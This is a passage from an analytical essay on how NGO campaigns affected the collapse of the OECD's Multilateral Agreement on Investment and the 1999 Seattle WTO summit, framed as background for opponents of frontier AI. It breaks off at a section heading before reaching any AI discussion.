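# When transnational activist campaigns have blocked international economic agreements, and what that implies for AI

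## How international economic agreements are made and stopped

Since the 1990s, coalitions of non-governmental organisations (NGOs), such as development, environmental and consumer groups, have tried to stop or change international agreements on trade and investment. Several of the agreements they opposed collapsed. Governments gave up on the Multilateral Agreement on Investment in 1998, and the European Parliament voted down the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement in 2012. Campaigners claimed both as victories. But trade talks also fail when nobody is protesting, because governments disagree about farm subsidies or a new president wants a different deal, so a protest may have contributed little to a collapse that followed it.

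How much the campaigns contributed to the failure of agreements also matters for AI. Opponents of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the work of building them, also want to stop something that powerful governments and companies favour. Whether they can use the trade campaigners' methods depends on how those methods worked, and above all on who had to refuse an agreement for them to succeed, because a company can build an AI model without a treaty.

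### What the agreements require

A government that joins a trade agreement accepts limits on its border measures and, increasingly, on its domestic policies. It promises to keep tariffs under agreed ceilings, to treat one member's goods no worse than another's, and not to favour domestic products through taxes or regulation. Newer agreements also cover patents, services, food standards and government purchasing, which is how health and environmental groups came to care about trade policy. Investment treaties protect foreigners who own assets in a country. The host government typically promises them compensation if it expropriates those assets, "fair and equitable treatment", and freedom to move their money out. Both kinds of treaty bind later governments as well as the one that signs, which is a large part of both their purpose and critics' objections to them.

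The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), based in Paris, is a group of mostly rich market economies that had fewer than thirty members in the mid-1990s. It mainly produces statistics, policy advice and common standards, but its members can also use it to negotiate binding agreements. Decisions require mutual agreement, so any member can block one by voting against it. A member that abstains lets the decision pass but isn't bound by it. Non-members have no vote, even on agreements that members may later invite them to sign.

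The World Trade Organization (WTO), in Geneva, is much broader. Its 166 members include most of the world's poor countries as well as the rich ones. The WTO succeeded the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in 1995. It administers the existing agreements, hears disputes between governments and hosts negotiations on new rules. Its highest body, the Ministerial Conference, meets roughly every two years. The organisation has little power of its own. According to the WTO's primer, member governments negotiate the rules, and if one breaks a rule, other members impose any trade sanctions, with the authorisation of the whole membership.

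WTO decisions pass by consensus. South Centre's *Implementation of Consensus in MC14 Preparations* (2026), a note from an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, quotes the rule that consensus exists if "no Member, present at the meeting when the decision is taken, formally objects". Silent or absent members count as assenting, but a single formal objection stops the decision. Van den Bossche's *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* therefore describes each of the 166 members as having a veto. This makes them formally equal, but *Decision-Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) points out that they differ in their ability to maintain a veto. A small country that depends on a larger one for aid or export markets may find it hard to be the only one objecting.

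In March 2026, the consensus rule kept an agreement on investment facilitation out of the WTO's rulebook. The agreement is plurilateral, meaning it binds only the members that join, but adding such an agreement to the rulebook still takes a consensus of the entire membership (South Centre, *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO*, 2026). When trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, 165 of the 166 members were reportedly in favour (Junio, *MC14 in Yaoundé*, 2026). India opposed the addition on the ground that such deals would let smaller groups shape the rules (The Wire, *WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference Ends in Deadlock and Exposes Deep Fault Lines*).

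At the same meeting, a ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, in place since 1998, expired because members could not agree to renew it. The consensus rule ended an existing policy in this case, whereas in the investment case it had kept out a new one. Consensus protects the fallback, which is whatever happens if the parties reach no agreement. When a new treaty is proposed, the fallback is usually that nothing changes, but when a temporary rule is up for renewal, the fallback is that it expires.

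### Investors who sue governments

Only governments can bring cases at the WTO, but many investment treaties let foreign investors sue the host government before an international tribunal, outside the national courts. Campaigners have directed much of their criticism at this system, called investor-state dispute settlement.

In 2011 Australia required cigarettes to be sold in plain packs without brand designs. Philip Morris Asia, a Hong Kong company, sued under a 1993 investment treaty between Hong Kong and Australia, arguing that the law had in effect taken its trademarks. In 2015 the tribunal declined to hear the claim because the company had acquired its Australian business to gain the treaty's protection when the dispute was already foreseeable. Australia kept its law, but New Zealand had held back a similar one while the legal challenges to Australia's were under way.

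UNCTAD's *Update on investor–State arbitrations* (2026), from the United Nations trade and development body, counts 1,463 known investor–state cases under treaties by the end of 2025, at least 56 of them filed that year. The true number is probably higher, since some proceedings stay confidential. Investors claimed $100 million or more in about 60% of cases, according to UNCTAD's *Recent trends in investor–State arbitration cases* (2025). IISD's *Record ICSID Caseload and Trends in FY2025* (2026) reports that 51% of concluded arbitrations at the World Bank's arbitration centre ended without damages. That figure does not settle whether the threat of claims deters governments from regulating, because the caseload does not include regulations that governments dropped to avoid a claim.

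### From mandate to entry into force

An agreement starts with a mandate, which sets out what negotiators may seek and what they may concede. In the European Union, the member governments authorise the European Commission to negotiate on their behalf. Refusing is easy at this stage, because few people outside the ministries notice when talks never open or a subject stays off the agenda.

Officials then bargain over a draft, usually in private. A government that is essential to the agreement can end the talks by leaving. If a less important government leaves, the others can continue without it, unless they are working in an organisation that requires consensus. Privacy matters a good deal to the negotiators, for reasons that the political scientist Robert Putnam worked out, discussed below.

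Signing a treaty fixes its text, but for most economic treaties it does not yet bind anyone, and a government can sign and never ratify. Ratification is the binding step, and in most democracies it requires parliament's approval. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, stresses that a parliament can only say yes or no, because every party must approve the identical text. Any amendment counts as a rejection unless all the other parties accept it. The share of votes required also varies. A treaty in the United States Senate needs two thirds, so 34 of the 100 senators can block it. In the 1960s American negotiators promised to give up a method of calculating import duties called the American Selling Price, and Congress refused. Partly because of that embarrassment, a 1974 law guaranteed later trade deals a yes-or-no vote. In some countries a constitutional court can also stop a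 treaty.

The last step is entry into force, and each treaty sets its own condition for it. A two-party agreement needs both parties, while larger agreements often need only some of their participants. After the Yaoundé meeting failed to renew the ban on electronic duties, 66 WTO members went ahead with a plurilateral E-Commerce Agreement in which they promise each other not to charge such duties. According to Junio, it enters into force once 45 have ratified, so 21 of the 66 could fail to ratify without stopping it.

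A veto holder is a government, parliament or court whose refusal is enough to stop an agreement. In a transnational campaign, groups in several countries share information and arguments and coordinate their efforts against one target. NGOs are never veto holders, so a campaign, however large it is, can stop an agreement only by changing what a veto holder does or what negotiators expect one to do.

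A campaign can lead to blocking, reshaping or displacement. Blocking means that an agreement under negotiation, or already signed, never takes effect. Reshaping means that it goes ahead on terms closer to what the campaign wanted. Displacement means that the blocked rules return through another forum, another treaty or national law, so a campaign can block an agreement and still lose much of what it was fighting for. The ban on electronic duties returned this way when 66 governments rebuilt it among themselves.

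### Why opinion at home reaches the negotiating table

In his article, Putnam explains how people outside a negotiation affect it. He describes diplomacy as a two-level game, in which a negotiator sits at one table with foreign counterparts and at another with parliament, party, ministries and interest groups at home, and needs an agreement that both groups will accept. Putnam calls the set of agreements that would win approval at home a country's "win-set", and a deal is possible only where the countries' win-sets overlap.

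Suppose two countries are dividing a gain of 100. Country A's parliament will approve any deal that gives A at least 30, and country B's parliament will approve any deal that gives B at least 40. Any split that gives A between 30 and 60 can therefore pass. Now a campaign in B hardens opinion until B's parliament insists on at least 60. A deal is still possible, but A can get no more than 40, so B's negotiator comes home with better terms than before. If the campaign pushes the demand up to 75, A can get at most 25, its parliament will refuse, and no deal is possible. Putnam shows the same progression in a diagram. The same kind of pressure can therefore reshape an agreement or block it, depending on its strength, and a campaign that wants only better terms may kill the agreement by pressing too hard.

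Putnam argues that a country's win-set, the range of agreements that could be ratified at home, is smaller when its citizens would lose less if the talks failed. Publicity tends to shrink the win-set further, because it draws in people who worry less about failure than the exporters and officials who were already following the talks. This is why most professional diplomats value secrecy. Politicians have also used publicity to try to widen support. In 1919 Woodrow Wilson toured the United States to build public support for the Treaty of Versailles, but the Senate rejected it. Putnam also observes that negotiators who expect a rejection at home may drop the talks before any parliament votes. A campaign can therefore succeed without a formal decision, which makes its influence hard to prove.

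### How campaigns work across borders

Putnam says little about activists who deal with one another without going through their governments. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink study them in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998). They describe transnational advocacy networks as groups in several countries that work on one issue, share values and constantly exchange information. They sort what these networks do into four kinds of politics. Information politics means quickly getting credible, usable facts to where they will have the most effect; in trade, the obvious example is a leaked treaty draft. Symbolic politics means using a striking event or story to make a remote subject vivid. Leverage politics means finding someone who has the power the network lacks, such as a minister who fears losing an election. Accountability politics means holding a government to something it has already promised.

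The book's best-known idea is the "boomerang". Groups that get nowhere with their own government look for allies abroad, who press foreign governments or international bodies, which then press the government at home. Sikkink (2005), in *Patterns of Dynamic Multilevel Governance and the Insider-Outsider Coalition*, gives the example of Chile, where an amnesty law prevented victims of Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship from bringing cases in court. They took their case to Spain, whose courts could hear charges of international crimes. The case led to Pinochet's arrest in London in 1998, and Chilean judges then began to reopen hundreds of cases at home.

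Sikkink herself thinks that most trade campaigns follow another pattern, which she calls "defensive transnationalization". Activists in Washington or Paris can already vote, lobby and march. They go international to protect laws they have already won, because their governments are moving decisions into bodies such as the WTO, where NGOs have no formal access. If so, a campaign's effects should appear mainly in national capitals, where the activists do have access. Even there they can lose, as when American campaigners worked hard to persuade Congress to reject both the North American Free Trade Agreement and the WTO, and Congress approved both.

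People at the time often credited the internet for the success of such campaigns. Boas (2000), in *From Santiago to Seattle*, reports a lecture in which Sikkink replied that anti-slavery campaigners had run effective networks in the age of post and railways, and that no network she had studied began purely online. Several listeners agreed that technology had not created the networks, but thought it had extended their reach enough to tip the balance against governments.

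### Telling cause from coincidence

Four kinds of evidence help to show whether a campaign caused an agreement to fail. The easiest to check is timing, which is better for ruling out a campaign as the cause than for proving its influence. If governments were deadlocked before the campaign began, the campaign cannot have caused the deadlock, although it may have made it harder to break.

The reasons a veto holder, such as a minister or parliament, gave at the time for stopping an agreement are better evidence than memoirs, but they can still mislead. Putnam notes that a negotiator may pass off a voluntary retreat as one forced by opposition at home, and that "I could never get it accepted at home" is also a standard way to extract better terms. So a government that has lost interest in a deal has a motive to blame protesters, and NGOs, which need members and donors, have a motive to take the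 credit. Statements deserve more trust when they go against the speaker's interests.

Judging a campaign's effect also requires knowing what else was going wrong. Governments' positions may have been too far apart, an election may have changed one side's aims, or the companies that first wanted the agreement may have lost interest. The loss of business support is easy to overlook because firms rarely announce it. The campaign added little if these problems would have stopped the agreement anyway, but it may have been decisive if they had only weakened it.

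The hardest judgement is what would probably have happened without the campaign. The campaign's counterfactual influence is the difference between that and what did happen, which can be a delay or a changed clause as well as a collapse. Putnam's study of the 1978 Bonn summit, where Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies and the United States agreed to free its oil prices, is an example of how to argue for a counterfactual. Putnam concludes that the three governments would very probably not have adopted these policies on that scale, or that soon, without the summit. His main evidence is that a faction in each government already wanted the policy but had been too weak to win alone. For a protest campaign, the equivalent evidence would be that a veto holder was divided or wavering when the pressure arrived. Even insiders cannot divide the credit precisely. One Japanese finance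 official attributed the 1978 decision 70% to foreign pressure and 30% to domestic politics, while a trade ministry official guessed fifty-fifty.

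## The Multilateral Agreement on Investment, 1995–1998: how publicity raised the price of signing

In May 1995 ministers from the OECD countries told their officials to write a treaty on foreign investment, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment (MAI), within two years. They expected little trouble. Companies' yearly investment abroad had grown from $50 billion in 1985 to nearly $350 billion in 1996 (Canner 1998, *The Multilateral Agreement on Investment*), and governments had been removing restrictions on it with little public protest. The talks ended without a treaty in late 1998. Campaigners deserve more credit for this than for most of their victories, but the agreement was in difficulty before many of them had read a draft.

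### What the draft would have done

The existing rules were scattered. Canner, who handled investment policy for the United States Council for International Business, a business lobby, counted some 1,600 bilateral investment treaties by 1996, most between a European country and a developing one. The OECD also had codes that committed its members to let capital move freely, but a government that broke them faced only criticism from other members. The MAI would have combined the strongest of these promises in one treaty and let both governments and companies enforce it.

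The draft defined investment as every kind of asset an investor owned or controlled, directly or indirectly. This included shares, patents, licences, contracts and mortgages as well as factories (Egan 2003, *Global Capitalism and the Internationalization of the State*). Governments would have had to treat foreign investors at least as well as their own companies, including when a foreign company sought to enter the market. They could not have required foreign investors to buy local parts or export a set share of their output.

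These duties applied to every sector of the economy unless a government listed an exception, an approach negotiators called "top-down". Under the WTO's agreement on services, by contrast, a government owes foreigners equal treatment only in the sectors it lists. The top-down method puts the risk of an oversight on the government, because the treaty covers anything that its officials forget to list or that does not yet exist.

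Three further devices limited what a government could do with its exceptions. Standstill barred it from adding new ones after joining, rollback required it to remove existing ones over time, and the ratchet barred it from restoring any it had given up. If a country listed as an exception a law that capped foreign ownership of newspapers at 30%, standstill would stop it from lowering the cap to 20% or extending it to broadcasters. If one government then raised the cap to 50%, the ratchet would stop the next from going back to 30%. Rollback had weakened by the end of the talks. UNCTAD's *Lessons from the MAI* (1999) notes that the text of April 1998 contained no duty to remove exceptions and left the matter to later rounds. A government could not have withdrawn from the treaty for the first five years, and after withdrawing it would still have owed the treaty's protections to existing investments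 for another fifteen.

The draft also included investor-state dispute settlement, which would have let investors claim compensation for expropriation and for measures with an equivalent effect. Negotiators thought this was routine, since bilateral treaties had long contained the same words. But fewer than one in ten of those treaties linked two OECD countries, according to UNCTAD, so rich countries had little experience of being sued by each other's companies. Canada was just beginning to gain that experience. After its parliament banned imports of a fuel additive, and trade in it between provinces, on health and environmental grounds, the American manufacturer, Ethyl, claimed damages under the investment rules of the North American Free Trade Agreement. The two sides eventually settled. Campaigners could point to the case when officials told them the clause was harmless.

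### Trouble before the protests

The United States had insisted on negotiating in the OECD, while European governments had at first preferred the WTO, which had a wider membership. The OECD looked easier because its members already favoured open investment and its committees had spent four years preparing. In *The Multilateral Agreement on Investment*, Henderson (1999), a former head of the OECD's economics department, argues that this confidence led governments to attempt too much. He lists about fifteen ways in which the MAI was meant to go beyond the OECD's existing rules, and concludes that the whole package, more than any one item, was too much for governments to accept.

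The largest disputes were between the United States and the European Union. The Americans wanted to stop governments from screening foreign investments before admitting them, and to limit exceptions for films and other cultural industries, which France and Canada were determined to protect. They also objected to a clause that would have let EU members keep treating each other better than outsiders. The Europeans wanted the treaty to bind the American states as well as the federal government. They also wanted an end to American laws, above all the Helms-Burton Act on Cuba, that punished foreign companies for investing in countries under American sanctions.

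In early 1997 the negotiators exchanged their lists of exceptions. Even governments with liberal investment policies asked for many. UNCTAD explains that some were bargaining chips, while others were precautions by governments unsure what the clauses would do. Either way, the lists were discouraging because they suggested that the treaty might open few markets that were not already open. Taxation, which mattered a good deal to companies, had largely dropped out of the talks by then.

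The treaty was not ready when the ministers met in May 1997, so they gave the negotiators another year. By then, NGOs had held one informal meeting with OECD officials, in December 1996, and had only recently obtained a draft. The campaign therefore cannot explain the missed deadline or the disagreements behind it.

### The leaks and what campaigners did with them

Published accounts give several dates in 1997 for the leak of the draft, mostly because more than one draft leaked. The earliest public text seems to be one that the OECD secretariat distributed to governments on 13 January, which appeared online as Multinational Monitor's *Multilateral Agreement on Investment* (1997). Public Citizen, an American consumer group, worked from a 147-page text dated February 1997. *The Corporate Rule Treaty*, an analysis of the confidential draft that campaigners passed round by e-mail, dates from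 that spring. Henderson dates the leak to August 1997, when a later consolidated text went online and set off a much larger wave of attacks. In France the draft of October 1997 mattered most, because *Le Monde diplomatique*, a left-wing monthly, published it online. So campaigners had the substance of the treaty by the spring of 1997, but the public controversy came in the autumn and winter.

The Global Nonviolent Action Database, a collection of case histories of protest, reports that Martin Khor, who directed the Third World Network in Malaysia, learned at the end of 1996 that negotiations were probably under way and alerted groups elsewhere. One of them was the Polaris Institute in Canada, where Tony Clarke obtained a copy of the draft agreement, added comments and sent it to an international mailing list. According to Global Policy Forum's *Multilateral Agreement on Investment*, the leak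 came from a source at the OECD. Lori Wallach, a lawyer at Public Citizen, rewrote the legal clauses in ordinary language. She called the plan to publicise the agreement the "Dracula Strategy", on the theory that daylight would be enough to kill it.

Having the text let groups in different countries make the same case without first agreeing on a common programme. An official French inquiry later found opponents throughout the OECD using similar terms, and traced their arguments to large environmental groups based in English-speaking countries. The text also let each national group pick out the clause that would hurt most at home. French film-makers worried about cultural policy, Canadians could point to the Ethyl case, and many Australians feared that foreign companies would plunder the country's assets. The coalition eventually included churches, trade unions, local governments and indigenous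 peoples' organisations, which agreed on little except their opposition to the treaty.

Campaigners also complained that the talks were secret. Henderson calls the charge unfounded, since ministers had announced the talks in a public communiqué, OECD staff had given press conferences, and the organisation had run a web page on the MAI since June 1996. He is right that the negotiations were no secret, but the draft was restricted, so people could not find out what it would oblige their government to do. Politicians were often no better informed. West Coast Environmental Law's *The Once and Future MAI* reports that few Canadian ministers knew how far the talks had gone, and that some members of the governing party called it a "stealth agreement". This made the leaks more damaging, because ministers and members of parliament learned from protesters about commitments their own officials were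 negotiating, and had to publicly defend a text they had never studied.

On 27 October 1997 the negotiators met representatives of more than 40 NGOs in Paris. The NGOs demanded an immediate suspension of the talks and left feeling that nobody had listened. In March 1998 an Australian parliamentary committee invited comments on the MAI by 30 April. It received 792 submissions, and the overwhelming majority opposed the agreement or objected to parts of it. Australian politicians could see from the submissions that signing would make enemies, although the count does not measure public opinion, since people content with the treaty had little reason to write. In Henderson's account, Australia had never expected more than a modest gain from the MAI, and official support declined further as the political risk grew and the text weakened.

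### How France came to refuse

France changed its position more visibly than any other government. In October 1997 a French delegate told an OECD meeting that the MAI was "a reasonable agreement". The following February demonstrators in Paris, with strong support from the film and arts world, attacked it as a threat to French culture. On 13 February 1998 the prime minister, Lionel Jospin, set four conditions for signing. The treaty must not legitimise American sanctions on foreign companies, endanger the "cultural exception", obstruct European integration or lower basic social and environmental standards (Lefort 1998, *Les relations économiques entre l'Union européenne et les Etats-Unis*).

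The United States also had doubts. Canner relates that at a high-level OECD meeting the same month, it declared that the MAI was not ready. The ministers met again on 27 and 28 April, when they had been due to sign the treaty, and instead agreed to a six-month pause for consultation, which France had requested. Mark Vallianatos, who followed the talks for Friends of the Earth in the United States, was surprised, because American negotiators had told campaigners only a week earlier to expect another session in July. He reported in *Update on MAI Negotiations* (1998) that France now wanted to end the negotiations altogether and Canada wanted to move them to the WTO, while Germany and some smaller EU countries still hoped to finish them.

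Jospin then asked Catherine Lalumière, a French member of the European Parliament, to consult the treaty's supporters and opponents. She wrote an interim report with Jean-Pierre Landau, a senior finance official. Olsen (1998) posted an English translation in *Global Civil Society*. Lalumière and Landau found almost no hostility to foreign investment itself. The objections were to the way the treaty limited governments. Earlier economic agreements had mostly imposed relative duties, under which a state could adopt any policy as long as it applied the same policy to foreigners and nationals. The MAI added absolute duties, such as the promise of "full and constant" protection, which a government could break even while treating everyone alike. Foreign investors, but not domestic companies, could enforce these duties before an international tribunal. Lalumière and Landau thought that each of these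 innovations could be justified on technical grounds, but that the combination was explosive.

They also blamed how governments had run the talks. Ministers had never debated the ratchet or investors' right to sue, and the top-down method had come before them only in a technical report attached to their 1995 declaration. Henderson objects that each country's own officials, not the OECD's staff, had the duty to warn ministers. He may be right about the staff, but his objection supports the finding that governments were at fault. Participants in the talks told Jean-Claude Lefort, a Communist member of the National Assembly, that French negotiators had not kept their ministers properly informed and had lacked a precise mandate.

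The report ruled out continuing with the existing text. It set seven conditions for a new agreement, among them that only governments could bring disputes, that the ratchet would be dropped, and that enough emerging economies would join. It left open whether to rebuild the treaty in the OECD or start again at the WTO. On 14 October 1998, two days after Jospin received the report, Robert Hue, leader of the Communist party, which belonged to Jospin's coalition, asked him in the National Assembly what he intended to do. Jospin replied that France would not return to the talks and would propose new ones at the WTO, according to the Assemblée nationale's official record, *Question au Gouvernement n° 823*.

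Jospin gave the loss of sovereignty to private interests as his main reason, but he also said the agreement might be of limited use to French companies. The United States had submitted 400 pages of reservations, including one that shielded the powers of its states, and Jospin joked that the treaty would presumably apply in Washington, D.C.

The remaining governments met informally the following week and agreed only to consult further. On 3 December 1998 the OECD announced that negotiations were no longer taking place.

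### Concessions that lost supporters

The campaign changed the treaty before helping to end it. From early 1997 the negotiators spent much of their time on labour and environmental standards, partly because of NGO pressure and partly because some governments wanted such rules. The chairman proposed a binding promise not to lower standards to attract an investment, and a note explaining that ordinary regulation did not count as expropriation. In April 1998 the ministers endorsed the point about regulation. If the MAI had gone ahead on these terms, this would have been a case of a campaign reshaping an agreement.

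The concessions did not satisfy the opponents. Many of them rejected the right of investors to sue, or any treaty that gave companies rights without duties, and a better clause on the environment could not resolve those objections. The concessions also annoyed business. According to Egan, the United States Council for International Business, which had advised the American negotiators and promoted the treaty around the country, opposed any mention of labour or environmental standards, even a non-binding one. Helmut Maucher, who headed the International Chamber of Commerce, said he was "not that supportive" because negotiators had added social wording at the last moment. Egan concludes that each attempt to win over the critics weakened the alliance behind the agreement.

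In Putnam's two-level game, a campaign kills a deal when it demands more than the foreign side can accept. The MAI also had a problem within each country, because changes that might have made the treaty tolerable to its opponents made it less valuable to its supporters. By the spring of 1998, nobody enthusiastically backed any version of the text.

But campaigners were only partly responsible for business's loss of interest. Companies had other complaints, several of which predated the protests. The agreement would not cover taxation, and the lists of exceptions left few new markets to enter. Most companies cared more about Asia and Latin America than about the OECD countries, where their investments were already fairly safe, and few emerging economies seemed likely to join. In their inquiry, Lalumière and Landau found that large companies in France also thought the MAI was only really interesting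 if emerging countries signed it.

Business did not turn against the treaty either. The French employers' federation still favoured an agreement in 1998. In April of that year, Vallianatos wrote that he thought much of the corporate grumbling was posturing and that business organisations still supported the treaty, although he had heard that some companies were worried about bad publicity. But the MAI lost the active help of companies that might have lobbied a reluctant parliament to ratify it. Politicians who received angry letters from opponents got little encouragement from business.

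### Who or what stopped it

Most campaigners have been willing to share credit with one another. Vallianatos told his colleagues in April 1998 that everyone involved in the campaigns could take credit and that they were "winning by a large margin". In the same message, he attributed the missed deadline to disagreements between governments as well as to public opposition. His point about governments deserves more weight than his celebration of the campaigns, because an activist has little reason to emphasize the other side's disagreements when describing his own movement's success.

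Some of the treaty's defenders give the NGOs even more credit. Rugman, in *The Political Economy Of The Multilateral Agreement On Investment*, argues that they defeated the MAI through a clever campaign of "misinformation and half truths", helped by poorly briefed ministers and by business leaders who would not defend the treaty in public. Some of the rhetoric was certainly exaggerated. One report for the Council of Canadians, a nationalist campaign group, warned that the treaty would hijack the democratic rights of people all over the world. Neumayer (1999), in *Multilateral agreement on investment*, finds that both the NGOs and the parliamentary inquiries misjudged what the MAI would have done.

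But misinformation does not explain why the argument over regulation was so effective. The draft did let investors claim compensation for measures equivalent to expropriation, and the negotiators themselves decided that the clause needed an explanatory note. Lalumière and Landau, who had no reason to flatter the protesters, found the NGOs well informed and their criticisms legally sound. Rugman disputes whether the campaign deserved to win, but he agrees that it did win.

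Henderson's explanation is more careful. He thinks the NGOs had some direct influence on the text, but that their decisive influence came from turning an obscure technical matter into a sensitive political issue, so that ministers who had barely noticed the MAI began to ask whether they wanted it. But he judges that the unresolved quarrels among governments probably did more than the protests to water the treaty down. Henderson is a firm economic liberal who considers most of the NGOs' arguments worthless and published his study with a business lobby, yet he neither belittles the protesters' influence nor, like Rugman, blames them for everything.

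UNCTAD lists the NGOs as one of several causes of the agreement's failure. The political climate had changed, with centre-left governments in several large countries and a financial crisis in Asia that made the free movement of capital look more dangerous. Business had lost interest, developing countries had no say in rules they were expected to adopt later, and many clauses remained in dispute. Governments had no urgent problem for the treaty to solve. Because the OECD works by consensus, one refusal could end the talks. The list is probably accurate, but it does not separate the causes that made the treaty weak from those that led a government to reject it.

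There is little sign that France's new government would have abandoned the MAI without the campaign against it. Jospin's Socialist-led coalition took office in June 1997, and its delegate still thought the treaty reasonable that October. By February the publicity had changed, under the same government. The change of government did make the campaign more effective, because a conservative government might have put up with the protests, and the Communists had leverage in the coalition that they would otherwise have lacked.

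The quarrel between the United States and Europe was more serious. Egan reports that the State Department supported the MAI, the office of the US Trade Representative opposed it and the Treasury took little interest. In 1997 President Clinton had also failed to get Congress to renew the guarantee of a yes-or-no vote on trade agreements. A treaty that imposed major obligations on the American states would have had poor prospects, but the Europeans had little to gain from one that imposed none.

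Even so, governments were finding ways around some of these obstacles. On 18 May 1998, during the pause, European and American leaders reached an arrangement in London on the sanctions over Cuba and Iran, and explicitly linked it to the MAI. It spared the French oil company Total from punishment for investing in Iran. Lefort, who had opposed the MAI from the beginning, thought it a fool's bargain because the Americans had not promised to repeal anything and Congress could ignore their offer. The French government also considered the matter unsettled. But the Commission and the British government, which then held the EU presidency, were plainly still looking for a compromise that would let the treaty go ahead.

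### What would probably have happened without the campaign

The ambitious treaty planned in 1995 would have failed even without the protests. By early 1997, before any large protest, governments had listed so many exceptions that little new liberalisation remained, and there is no sign that the United States and Europe would have given up their main demands.

A weak treaty was a real possibility in the autumn of 1997. Governments often sign agreements that achieve less than they hoped, especially after three years of work, and the long lists of exceptions would have made this one easy to join. Officials had already agreed on many of the clauses. If the MAI had stayed in their hands, ministers could have extended the deadline again and then approved a thin text that preserved investors' right to sue. They could also have let the talks fade away, given American doubts and companies' lack of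 enthusiasm. It is hard to say which was more likely, but by the autumn of 1998 the possibility of a thin treaty had almost disappeared.

The campaign is the best explanation for that change, and France very likely would not have refused in October 1998 without it. The French conditions followed the Paris protests within days or weeks, and Jospin told the National Assembly that his government had set them once the risks became clear and part of the public was alarmed. He had a motive to present himself as responsive to voters, but the delegate's approval a few months earlier supports his account. Some protests came too late to matter much. The ministers had already agreed to the pause when hundreds of people blockaded a conference in Montreal in May 1998 and the police arrested more than a hundred.

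The French refusal did not by itself make a treaty impossible. The MAI was to be a free-standing agreement, so the other 28 members could have tried to conclude it among themselves, as 66 WTO members did with their rules on electronic commerce in 2026. The EU countries would have found it awkward to proceed without France, but more broadly, hardly anyone wanted the treaty enough to make the effort. The campaign gave a wavering French government a reason to leave, and the others were not interested enough to continue without it. If large companies had urgently needed the treaty, the same protests might have won only better clauses.

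By this point, governments stood to lose votes by signing the MAI and almost nothing by abandoning it. UNCTAD quotes one negotiator as saying that "the success of the negotiations would have the same result as their failure". Companies kept investing abroad, and governments kept signing bilateral treaties with many of the same protections.

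## Seattle, 1999: what street protest did to a trade summit

A year after the OECD gave up on the MAI, the European Union was trying to get investment rules onto the agenda of the WTO, where Jospin had said new talks belonged. It wanted them in a new "round", a set of negotiations on many subjects in which a government can accept a loss on one subject in return for a gain on another. The previous round had created the WTO. Ministers from the 135 member governments met in Seattle from 30 November to 3 December 1999 to launch the next one by approving a declaration that would set its subjects and timetable. Tens of thousands of people demonstrated outside, and the ministers went home without a declaration.

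Keith Rockwell, for many years the WTO's chief spokesman, wrote for the Wilson Center (2024) that it is "folklore" to credit the activists with this failure. He is mostly right about the blockade. Pressure from American trade unions did more damage to the talks than the blockade did, though it also set back some of what the unions wanted.

### The blockade

Moon (2003), in *From Seattle and Doha to Cancun*, puts the crowd at 45,000 at its peak and the number of NGOs attending at nearly 800. The protesters and NGOs had different aims. Unions wanted the WTO to enforce minimum labour standards. Environmental groups were angry about WTO rulings against national laws, such as an American measure to protect sea turtles from shrimp nets. Other NGOs had campaigned against any new round of trade talks, as Khor (1999) reported from Seattle, and some from poor countries had been lobbying their own governments.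 The marchers included both left-wing opponents of capitalism and right-wing opponents of any organisation above the nation-state.

On the morning of 30 November activists formed human barricades around downtown Seattle. The United Nations secretary-general, Kofi Annan, and the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, could not get from their hotels to the theatre where they were due to open the conference. Neither could Charlene Barshefsky, the US Trade Representative, who was chairing it. Stephen Dunphy, a Seattle Times reporter, had slipped past the barricades through a hotel's back entrance. In Crosscut's *Finding WTO significance beyond the protests* (2009), he recalls sitting for hours in a mostly empty theatre while Mike Moore, the WTO's new director-general, paced the stage and talked on the phone. Towards noon the organisers cancelled the ceremony.

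Most of the demonstrators were peaceful, but some smashed shop windows, and the police used tear gas and rubber bullets. By 2 December the police had arrested about 500 people and the mayor had closed 50 blocks to anyone without official business, according to PBS NewsHour's *Agendas Clash As Trade Talks Begin* (1999). Merchants estimated their lost sales at $7 million.

### Whether lost time sank the declaration

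The blockade may have stopped the declaration directly by taking time the ministers needed. *WTO Failure in Seattle and the Implications for Future Negotiations* (Nguyen 1999), a participant's memo from the following week, offers some support for this. Meetings ran late all week, and on Friday afternoon a number of delegates still believed they could have finished a declaration with more time. A senior official said that the police and the convention centre would not let them continue past midnight. In its briefing note on the final day, the WTO told journalists that the conference "had simply run out of time".

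But the blockade accounted for only a few of the lost hours. Chakraborty (1999), who covered the meeting for the Hindustan Times, put the disruption at five hours, and the main event lost was a ceremony. One official told reporters that the WTO had decided to "drop all the ceremonial business and get on with the real work" (RTÉ's *Protests disrupt world trade summit*). Ministers held a working lunch, and Moore announced that their formal speeches would begin at three o'clock, as scheduled (WTO's *Director-General's Press Statement* (1999)). He also said the negotiating groups were "in full swing", but according to the WTO's own chronology, ministers did not start negotiating until the next day. That still left them most of three days to bargain.

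More time might not have helped. Barshefsky said on the last night that they could have stayed "maybe for five more days, it wouldn't have mattered" (The Austin Chronicle's *New World Disorder*). As chair, she had reason to blame the task rather than her handling of it, but the course of the talks supports her. On Wednesday the EU's agriculture commissioner said he could accept substantial reductions in "all forms" of export subsidies. By Friday, after France raised concerns, the EU wanted that phrase removed. It also withdrew support for a working group on genetically modified products, because ministers from its member states had overruled the Commission. Positions were hardening as the deadline approached, and a longer meeting would have given governments more time to reconsider concessions as well as to compromise.

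The disorder soured the mood. Demonstrators roughed up several delegates, including a trade minister, and Latin American governments formally complained. But a speaker at a conference held by American intelligence officials the following year argued that the Japanese delegation went home relieved, because in the chaos nobody had pressed it hard on its protections for farmers.

The WTO's previous ministerial conference, held in Geneva in May 1998, suggests that ministers can reach agreement despite a riot. Violent protests shut down the city's diplomatic quarter, but the ministers still agreed to a ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions. Malaysia, Pakistan and others nearly blocked the ban, and the Geneva agenda was much shorter than the one in Seattle.

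### From the unions to the president

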